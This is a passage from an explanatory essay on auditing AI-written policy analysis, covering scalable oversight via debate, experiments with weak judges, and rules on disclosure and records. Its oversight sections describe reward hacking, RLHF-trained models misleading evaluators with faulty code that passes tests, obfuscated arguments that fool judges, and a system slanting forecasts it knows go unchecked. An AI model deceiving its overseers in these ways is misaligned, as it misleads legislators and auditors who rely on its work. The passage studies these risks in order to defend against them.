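2. Compare the cited text with the claim. Check who was studied, where, when, and which way the result went. This catches the college students cited as children, and it would have caught Carney's article. At 20 minutes a source, 522 sources would take one person more than four weeks, so the auditor should start with those that the conclusions depend on. Quotations from judges and statutes come first, since they are quick to check and do the most damage if they are false.

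3. Rerun the calculations. The health report said antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800 percent between 1993 and 2009. Its source found an eightfold rise between 1995 and 2005, and eight times as many is an increase of 700 percent. A check like that takes minutes, while rebuilding a model can take weeks. For a bill, the equivalent is to apply the draft to a few invented people, including a parent who owes no tax and one who lives in Washington, D.C.

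4. Search for omitted evidence. In a consultation, read a random sample of responses before looking at the tool's themes. A hundred responses give a 95 percent chance of meeting any theme that 3 percent of people raised, but only a 63 percent chance for a theme raised by 1 percent. Users of the Department for Transport's tool took an average of 160 minutes to review themes against 100 responses. Even a careful sample can miss the one engineer who spotted a fatal flaw, and a consultation is not a vote, so technical submissions deserve a separate reading. For a review of research, give someone who disagrees with the conclusion a day to look for missing studies.

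5. Ask for the model version and the drafting record, meaning the instructions, the files supplied, the raw output and the later edits. This can turn suspicion of AI use into fact and show which passages need the closest check, though it cannot show that any passage is right. It costs the author almost nothing if the record exists. Otherwise it may be impossible: a South Dakota legislator, Representative Odenbach, told News From The States that he had asked the chatbot Grok for first drafts of bills but could not recall which ones.

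The first four steps work whether or not a machine wrote the document. Anyone can confirm that a cited paper does not exist, but the claim that a chatbot invented it is an inference until the author admits it or the record shows it. The auditor should report the two findings separately, because leading with the inference invites an argument about chatbot use instead of the error.

One invented reference is also a reason to widen the search, because it means nobody opened the source before publication. The corrected version needs its own audit, since corrections to both the health report and Deloitte's introduced new errors.

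### When checking takes longer than writing

There is a good case for these tools when the job is to read a lot of text. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and would save £1.5 million to £4 million a year if used on all of them. The tool also reads every response, whereas officials facing a large consultation sometimes read only a sample. But the department's estimate of 15,000 hours saved so far assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response. If they would have read only a sample, the tool saves fewer hours but gives a fuller picture.

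A model's consistency is useful, but it also means that a model that misunderstands a theme may get it wrong throughout, whereas a tired official's mistakes are scattered. On the Scottish question with the reversed ranking, reviewers removed 148 labels, 84 of them for theme A. Errors that cluster like this are easier to find and fix, if someone checks before the results are published.

Checking a label is quick. The median was 23 seconds in the Scottish test and 19 in the benefits one. Checking a bill or a summary is slower, and a draft that fails may be worth nothing. If a reviewer has to rewrite every failed draft from scratch, the model saves time only when:

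share of drafts that pass > time to check one ÷ time to write one

Suppose an analyst needs an hour to write a bill summary and ten minutes to check a model's version. The model saves time only if more than one draft in six passes. At the 3 percent pass rate that the Congressional Research Service reported, 100 summaries would take about 114 hours with the model and 100 hours without it. A failed draft often contains something usable, which lowers the pass rate needed to save time, but a reviewer who trusts fluent text too much will pass some drafts that should fail.

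A House staffer can get a draft bill from a chatbot in a minute, but a lawyer in another office then spends the afternoon repairing it. The staffer saves time and so has no reason to stop, even if Congress as a whole is worse off. Staffers also told *Politico* that they learn less about an issue when they don't have to draft the bill, so the lawyer has fewer people to ask what it means.

The Office of the Legislative Counsel already has software that could shift some of this work back to staffers. Its Comparative Print Suite shows how a proposal would change existing law, and returns an error when it cannot find the place to make the change. If staffers had to run their drafts through it before sending them, they would find many of the wrong citations themselves, and the lawyers could spend their time working out whether the member wanted a credit or a grant.

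## Checking an analyst more capable than the checker

The lawyers in Congress who repair chatbot-drafted bills know more about drafting than the chatbots do. An auditor, by contrast, may have to check an AI system that understands tax law, labour markets and statistics better than anyone available to check it. The auditor is then a weak verifier, a person or model that must judge whether an analysis is right but could not have produced it. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. They study it mainly to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot grade, but some of their methods also apply to policy analysis.

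### Finding an answer and checking one

Many answers are much easier to check than to find. A tax lawyer might need a month to find a loophole in a 900-page bill, but once she points to the two clauses that create it, a legislator can confirm it in ten minutes. If she reports instead that the bill has no loopholes, the legislator would have to search all 900 pages to be sure.

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps. Someone who cannot follow the proof can still rely on the result, as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement it has proved. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses Lean to verify one of its main theorems about overseeing AI. Relying on an ordinary proof is riskier. For example, an early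 version of a follow-up paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), had an error in its main theorem, which three of its current authors found and fixed.

Software can confirm that an analyst multiplied correctly and that the code matches the bill, but it can't verify a policy forecast the way Lean verifies a mathematical proof. No definition or axiom implies, for example, that 80 percent of parents will claim a child benefit.

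### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping a weak judge by having two equally capable AI systems argue in front of it:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
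5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so over many debates training rewards whatever wins.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

A debate can be short because it follows only the most disputed line of argument. Suppose one system, Alice, reports that 160,000 of the 200,000 children in a state's records qualify for the child benefit, and another, Bob, disputes this number. Alice has to split the records in half and give a count for each half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and Bob identifies which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 18 splits a single record is left, and the judge settles the dispute by checking that child's date of birth.

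Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to describe how far this method could go. They model the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system supplies an answer and the judge only has to check it, the judge can handle the class NP. In a debate about a question q, Alice wins with best play on both sides if

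∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with x₂, and so on until the judge accepts her case. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

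The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies H without mistakes. The researchers present it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Debate also needs evidence that neither side can fake. The researchers point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never revealed.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4 percent of digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

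### Flaws that nobody can find

Real systems have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both systems that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't find out which without factoring the number, which isn't feasible if the number is large enough. Alice can divide any range he challenges in the same way.

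Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It came up in practice when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looked plausible, and an equally expert opponent could tell that the conclusion was wrong but could not find the error. An honest debater's argument may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it too contains an error they cannot find, so the judge cannot easily tell the two situations apart.

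Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, avoids the problem by requiring the whole argument in writing. The honest system needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge answers a small, fixed number of questions. In one of the paper's examples, a language model drafts a law, and the human rater reads only a fixed number of sentences singled out by the debate, however long the law is. But the written argument has to proceed in steps that a person could check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

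Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, does not require the full argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice's reward is

direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the verdict is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If Bob gave a true claim a probability of 60 percent and Alice said that was too low, she gains 0.4. Earlier rounds work similarly, but they compare Bob's probability with the ones he gives for the smaller claims.

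Bob can now assign probabilities instead of finding the flaw. In the large-number example, he can give each of the ten ranges a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably contains none, and Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten, he is off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

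But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their steps a little. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the steps add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. When no stable argument exists, the judge rejects the claim even if it is true.

### A dispute over jobs

CBO's 2014 estimate that a $10.10 federal minimum wage would eliminate 500,000 jobs is a good test for these methods. Suppose Alice defends the estimate and Bob argues that the loss would be near zero.

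Alice and Bob would quickly agree on CBO's formula. Bob would attack the factor of 4.5 by which CBO increased the elasticity, because replacing that factor nearly eliminated the losses in Hoces de la Guardia's reconstruction. Alice would defend the wage data behind it. A judge with a spreadsheet could confirm that both sides had calculated their factors correctly.

The judge would still have to decide which factor better predicts what employers will do. Alice might point to states where fewer teenagers had jobs after the minimum wage rose. Bob might reply that jobs for teenagers were already disappearing there, and name neighbouring states where the same thing happened without a wage increase. Alice would say that those neighbours depend on different industries. The debate is then about how many teenagers would have had jobs in the states that raised their minimum wage if they had not raised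 it. Nobody can observe that number, so the judge never learns the true answer.

The debate would still have been useful, because it would have reduced a dispute over 500,000 jobs to a question about which states to compare. But economists disagree on that question after years of study, and a lay judge would probably side with whoever argued it better.

The theorems do not help here, because they treat careful human judgement as the standard of truth. They guarantee at most that a short debate will reach the verdict that people would have reached by checking everything. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a human checker can also make mistakes when carrying out a check. Applying its guarantees requires knowing how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. I know of no measurement of either rate for disputes about employment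 effects.

Prover-estimator debate would probably end with Bob giving Alice's choice of comparison states about a 50 percent chance of being right, and Alice unable to show that this was too high or too low. She would lose, and the judge would accurately report that nobody had established the 500,000 figure, but the legislature would still need an estimate.

Alice might do better by relying on many studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Their example uses drug trials, but the same reasoning applies to employment studies. Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. At least five of the 20 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 20/5, or 4.

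| Chance that each claim is wrong | Majority of studies (ρ = 4) | Chain of 20 steps that must all be right (ρ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | At most 4% | At most 20% |
| 2% | At most 8% | At most 40% |
| 30% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

These limits hold even if the errors are related, for example because several studies use the same data. But employment studies are not 98 percent reliable. At 30 percent, the limit for the majority of studies is 120 percent, which rules out nothing. And even if most studies found some job losses, that would not show that the number is 500,000.

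### Experiments with weak judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Debate helped the judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. The advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so part of the benefit comes from debaters finding the right passage.

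An auditor usually has the documents and needs help with the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images and used weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But when the judges had all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

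Two later experiments used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge disputed claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, across five versions of the experiment.

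| Correct verdicts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but the judges still got 30 to 42 percent of the answers wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 16-point gain in the second experiment overstates the benefit, because the people who saw debates started ten points below those who had a single adviser, and the two groups' final scores differed by nine points.

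Questioning an AI analyst alone may not be enough to avoid being misled. In the COVID-19 experiment, when judges with a single adviser started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent still had the right answer at the end, even though they could question the adviser. Advisers who argued for the right answer persuaded a larger share, winning over 75 percent of the judges who had started out wrong.

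Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Voting after a debate raised accuracy from 43 to 63 percent, and giving confident judges more weight produced 65 percent. A discussion of three to ten minutes after the debate did not improve accuracy, but this is weak evidence about Oregon's panels, which had four days. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges.

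Results for weaker AI judges in the same study were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Critics and clearer explanations

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, a second criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the criticism than with the solver's output alone. In the other two, the criticism made no difference. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

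Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an auditor can easily test a critic beforehand on analyses with known errors. The auditor should also ask the critic for objections that a person can test, such as an input for which the code gives the wrong answer.

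Debate can also make training safer. A model trained to win a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

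In early runs, however, the critics won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which also leaves less room for the complicated but valid objections that are common in policy analysis.

Another approach is to train the analyst to be easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a smaller model can verify. This training can make the strong model less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the strong model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The translations appeared easier to check and accuracy did not fall, but the method still needs testing on people. An auditor would also have to confirm that the translation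 matches the original analysis.

### When experts are the answer key

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, which policy disputes and research planning often lack. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Each model's score has a margin of about ten points either way, so most of the models could have been guessing.

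The researchers themselves often disagreed. Four of them scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was 53 percent before discussion and 68 percent afterwards among judgements made with strong confidence. It reached 77 percent only for pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that little effort had gone into the models' answers, so both might do better with more time.

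TASTE is good evidence that models were worse than experts at predicting expert opinion in August 2026. But a test like this could not identify a model with better judgement than the experts, because the model would lose a point every time it was right and they were wrong. An AI system that forecast the effects of laws better than economists would be penalised in the same way if it were scored on agreement with them.

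### Persuasive and wrong

Human approval is a risky substitute for known correct answers. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared how well people could judge a model's answers before and after this training. Afterward, people were more likely to accept wrong answers as right. In programming tasks, the trained models wrote faulty code that passed all of the evaluators' own tests, was harder to read, and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

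Readers of policy analysis also look for familiar errors. An AI analyst trained on the approval of budget staff might learn to avoid double counting and mismatched totals, which staff notice, without getting better at predicting how many parents will claim.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate. Khan's team had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but each of those debaters faced an equally persuasive opponent, while a voter talking to a chatbot hears only one side.

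An opponent does not remove the problem entirely. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong early framing. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure does not describe the effect of typical jargon or padding, but a system trained to win debates would also keep the techniques that sway judges.

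### Two views of a superhuman analyst

Some researchers expect people will be able to audit analysts far more capable than themselves. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, describes the hope that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, they will fully understand why it is correct. A superhuman analyst might be better at explaining as well as forecasting. It could find a comparison that makes an effect obvious, or answer a legislator's questions for as long as she liked. If it tried to hide an error, an equally capable rival would have a strong incentive to expose the error, and people can often confirm an error they could not have found themselves.

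The opposing view is that an analyst's accuracy may come from patterns that cannot be broken down into steps anyone can check. An experienced doctor sometimes knows that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why. An AI system that has studied thousands of benefit programmes might similarly combine many weak signals to predict that 71 percent of parents will claim a benefit. Its explanation could be a plausible story composed afterwards, and a rival could attack the story without showing that the number was wrong. Irving and colleagues concede that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts the judge does not understand, and on ways of combining evidence that people have not worked out.

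The evidence so far is mixed. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. They also cite a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but all four succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger.

Policy analysis is harder for a less capable checker to judge than Go, the example optimists like. A novice who cannot judge a master's move can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score, because the rules of Go settle who won. Two AI systems cannot play out a minimum wage increase and count the jobs. They could only simulate it, and they would then dispute the simulation's assumptions.

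I think the optimists are probably right about the parts of an analysis that rest on law, arithmetic, code and documents, where a rival can point to an error and a person can confirm it. The sceptics have the better case on behavioural forecasts. For these, an auditor can ask for both the system's forecast and the range that its checkable evidence supports. Suppose the system predicts that 71 percent of parents will claim, while the ten most similar programmes had claim rates between 60 and 75 percent. The evidence makes 71 percent plausible, so a legislature that uses this forecast is trusting the system only to choose a number within that range. If the system had predicted 90 percent, the legislature would also have to trust it for the 15 points above the range.

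Irving and colleagues suggest that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, even from a stronger system. Rejecting such answers has a drawback for budget estimates, because an unexplained forecast might be more accurate than an explained one.

### Trusting a track record

A government could also trust the system because its past forecasts were accurate. People trust weather forecasts this way without understanding the models, and the measures of error that auditors apply to CBO's baseline would work for an AI system too. The system could build a good record on monthly tax receipts or benefit claims within a few years. That record would be much better evidence than a persuasive explanation, if someone outside the developer's control stores each forecast before the outcome is known.

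The method works less well for rare events. Suppose a legislature wants to be 95 percent confident that a system makes disastrous errors in fewer than 1 percent of its forecasts. It would need about 300 forecasts in a row without a disastrous error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the country passed ten major laws a year with measurable effects, collecting that many forecasts would take 30 years.

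Policies that take years to show results are hard to audit because AI systems change quickly. By the time the outcome of a ten-year estimate is known, the developer will have replaced the system many times. The new version may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not. Auditors can run the new version on old laws, but its training data may have included the outcomes.

A track record may not cover the kind of question a novel policy raises. CBO's accuracy on insurance coverage under the Affordable Care Act was a poor guide to its accuracy on subsidies. Similarly, correctly predicting the effects of a hundred tax rate changes is little evidence that a system can predict the effects of a universal basic income, which no country has sustained at full scale for decades. A dishonest system could also keep a record that looks perfect by forecasting accurately when someone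 will soon check the result and slanting the forecasts that nobody can check.

Governments can learn more from a track record if they ask for forecasts that can be checked early. Before the child benefit starts, the state could have the system predict the number of claims in each county for each of the first six months. With 40 counties, that makes 240 forecasts. A wrong assumption about the claim form would affect all of them, so they would expose it quickly, though they would not be 240 independent tests. If the system predicted that 71 percent of parents would claim by a certain date and only 50 percent did, legislators would know within half a year that the cost estimate needed revising. The claims would not test the system's estimate of lost income tax, which depends on what would have happened without the benefit.

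## Setting disclosure and audit rules for AI-generated analyses

Most of the checks described so far work only if whoever produces an analysis discloses material such as code, data or a forecast stored before the outcome was known. The CBO Show Your Work Act would require this of one agency, and several British and American rules already require parts of it from many others. Those rules were mostly written for people working with spreadsheets, but a standard for analyses written by language models could build on them.

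### A cancelled rail franchise

In August 2012, Britain's Department for Transport announced that the company First would run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. On October 3 it cancelled the franchise competition. Its staff had made serious errors in calculating how much backup money a bidder's parent company should promise in case the franchise ran out of cash. The failure cost taxpayers at least £50 million, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*.

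The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that officials sized the backup loans with a model the department had built for another purpose. The model gave its results in constant prices, but officials read them as ordinary cash amounts, so the figures were nearly 50 percent too low. The model also assumed that revenue would change by 1.4 percent for each 1 percent change in GDP, while the guidance to bidders used 1.8 percent. A committee of senior officials then set the final amounts by its own judgement instead of the department's published method, and ministers received inaccurate reports of how it had done so.

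A second analyst could have caught the confusion over prices by checking the units. But reviewers identified significant risks during the competition, and officials put finishing on time ahead of dealing with them. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists inadequate quality assurance and the department's disregard for its own guidance among the failings.

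The government then reviewed its models and in 2015 issued a rulebook, *The AQuA Book*, now in its second edition (Government Analysis Function, 2025). The book uses "shall" for binding rules and "should" for rules that must be either followed or the departure explained. Someone other than the analyst shall check every analysis, however quick or simple. Analysts should log each assumption, its effect on the result and the name of whoever made it. Departments should publish a list of their most important models at least once a year, though they may leave out models for policies still under development.

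The book treats most AI models as "black boxes" whose workings are hard to inspect, and puts more weight on having experts validate their outputs. It does not require anyone to publish the instructions given to a model. The checker may also work in the analyst's department, which falls short of a public audit.

Departments mostly enforce the rules themselves. Each department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, is responsible for having proper checks, and departments can grade themselves with the *Quality assurance maturity model* (2025). But the Department for Education's checks missed a mistake in school funding allocations for 2024–25, and the department then commissioned and published an outside review.

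### American rules on official information

The Information Quality Act of 2000 directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set standards for information that federal agencies publish. OMB's 2002 guidelines require influential analyses to be transparent enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce. If the data must stay confidential, the agency has to check its results especially rigorously and disclose which checks it ran. People affected by an error can ask for a correction and appeal a refusal.

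They have little recourse after that. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a salt industry group's attempt to obtain the data behind a study of salt and blood pressure, holding that the act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness. That leaves enforcement to the agencies and OMB, which told agencies in 2019 to answer requests within 120 days.

President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) on May 23, 2025, the day after the "Make America Healthy Again" report came out with invented references. The order tells agencies to acknowledge uncertainty and explain their assumptions. It also requires them to publish the data and models, including source code, behind scientific information with a substantial effect on policy, subject to limits such as privacy. Agencies have to publish this material without waiting for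 a request, according to the Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"*.

This is the closest existing rule to a duty to publish runnable code. Its weakness is enforcement, because a senior appointee in each agency handles alleged violations. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* objects that the order gives political appointees oversight of research. An official could use the same powers to open a bad study to scrutiny or to suppress an awkward one. *Implementation of Trump's science executive order prioritizes AI* (Reilly, 2025) reports that guidance issued under the order also urges agencies to explore AI tools. The order may therefore increase the number of analyses that need checking.

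A separate OMB memorandum, M-25-21, covers agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, access to public programmes, and health, according to ML Strategies (2025). Agencies must test such systems before use, provide human oversight and stop using those that do not comply. They must also publish a list of their AI uses every year and justify any waivers, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The high-impact category would include a system that decides who gets food assistance, but probably not one that drafts a cost estimate for Congress.

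Even the duty to publish a list has proved hard to enforce. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) found in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had not met the administration's own minimal standards.

### Prompts that nobody has to keep

Auditors can review the drafting record of an analysis only if officials kept it. In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained when federal law requires agencies to keep such records. A prompt is likely to be a federal record if officials save it in an agency system and either share it with colleagues or use it for official business. If the prompt stays on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the agency has not necessarily "received" it.

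Agencies may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. Suppose an official has a chatbot estimate the claim rate for a new benefit, saves the exchange and copies the number into a report. The agency must keep the report for as long as its rules for reports require, but it could probably delete the exchange that day. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which fail to create records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight. For policy analysis, an agency could fix this simply by classifying the whole exchange as part of the report's file and keeping both for the same period.

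### The British register of algorithms

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to publish a record of certain software tools. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting people, so the Consult tool for sorting public comments has a record. A model that estimates demand for a public service to inform policy is normally exempt, as is an official's occasional use of a chatbot to summarise meetings.

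If a British department used a language model to forecast how many parents would claim a child benefit, the AQuA Book would require someone to check the forecast, but the public might never learn that a language model had produced it. If the department used the same model to sort parents' letters about the benefit, it would have to publish a record of that use.

The policy sets no penalty for failing to publish. Even so, before the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified by March of that year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports a total of 125 records by spring 2026, up from about 70 a year earlier. This is real progress, but a department would not be marked down for tools it had failed to identify.

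### EPA and the confidential health studies

Requiring public data can also exclude good evidence. In 1993, Harvard researchers published a study that had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities and linked soot to early death. This study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data became the basis for much of the estimated benefit of air pollution rules, including the tens of billions of dollars a year estimated for EPA's mercury rule. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so the public could not see the data.

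Critics in Congress and industry called this "secret science". Their aim was reasonable, since companies that have to spend billions of dollars because of a study should be able to check whether its results hold up. In 2018, EPA proposed to rely only on studies with data available for independent validation. The final rule, issued in January 2021, was milder, requiring the agency to give such studies greater consideration and allowing its administrator to make exceptions.

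The main objection, as Harvard EELP summarises it, is that many public health studies use personal data that nobody can publish, so the policy would limit the number and quality of studies EPA could use. Removing names is often not enough, because a record with a date of death, an age and a small town may still identify one person. The rule would also have favoured studies of laboratory animals, which raise no privacy problem.

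The rule lasted less than a month. On January 27, 2021, a federal judge in Montana found that it was substantive rather than a matter of internal procedure, so EPA had been wrong to put it into effect immediately. EPA had based the rule on a power that covers only internal procedure. The new administration asked the judge to cancel the rule, and he did on February 1. No court decided whether the policy was sensible, and the 2025 science order has revived part of it.

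Outsiders had already checked the Harvard study without its data being public, though the dispute proceeded as if a study could be checked only with public data. The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and carmakers fund jointly, gave an independent team access to the confidential data from both studies. In 2000 the team reported that it had largely reproduced the original results and that those results held up under other methods. The Harvard study had thus passed a harder test than most studies with public data face.

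Governments can offer similar access routinely. In a secure data centre, approved researchers analyse confidential records on the government's computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. This protects privacy fairly well, but approval can take months, which is too slow for most bills. Anyone who audits with a language model would also need to run it inside the centre, because sending tax returns to a company's servers would undermine that protection.

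Synthetic data, artificial records with statistical patterns similar to those in the real ones, are faster to use. They preserve only the patterns their makers thought to copy, so estimates of the pass-through deduction could easily be wrong if nobody had modelled the wages each business pays. In the best arrangement, an auditor writes and tests code on synthetic records, then government staff run it on the real ones and return the totals. The Census Bureau offered this service for a survey linked to earnings records, and the Urban Institute, a research group, has worked with the IRS on a similar system for tax data.

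### An audit package

The existing rules cover perhaps half of what an auditor would need. The table lists a fuller set of rules, using the child benefit estimate as an example.

| Item | For the child benefit | Closest existing rule | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and claim list | $172 million a year relative to current law, and every claim it depends on | AQuA Book: log of assumptions (advisory) | A type and a check for each claim |
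| Sources | The survey behind the 200,000 children and the study behind the 80 percent | AQuA Book: log of data (advisory) | The exact passage, and the name of a person who read it |
| Runnable code | A script that produces $172 million | US science order | A successful test by an outsider on a clean computer |
| Data or an access route | The survey file, or how to apply to use it | US science order, with privacy limits | A route for confidential data, with the waiting time |
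| Model version and instructions | The exact model, prompts, files and later edits | US records law, if officials saved and used them | Publication, including discarded runs |
| Sensitivity tests | $148 million if parents claim for 70 percent | AQuA Book: measure uncertainty (advisory) | Tests that the auditor chooses |
| Dated forecasts | Claims by the end of the first year | None that requires a settlement rule | The forecast and a rule for settling it |
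| Adverse review | A critic's case that the claim rate is too high | AQuA Book: a separate checker (binding) | A critic who has a reason to find errors |

The discarded runs matter because a language model may give a different answer each time. Suppose one run in ten gives a cost low enough to please the bill's sponsor. An analyst who runs the model 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one such answer, and could publish it with an accurate record of that run alone. The log cannot replace the code, because the company may withdraw the model before an auditor can repeat the prompts.

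A forecast needs a settlement rule because people can accept the same records and still disagree about what happened. The child benefit's analyst could call the 80 percent forecast nearly perfect because the benefit was claimed for 161,000 children, which was 80.5 percent of the survey's count but only 70 percent of the children who were eligible. The package should therefore specify the date, dataset and denominator in advance, and who decides if one of them becomes unavailable.

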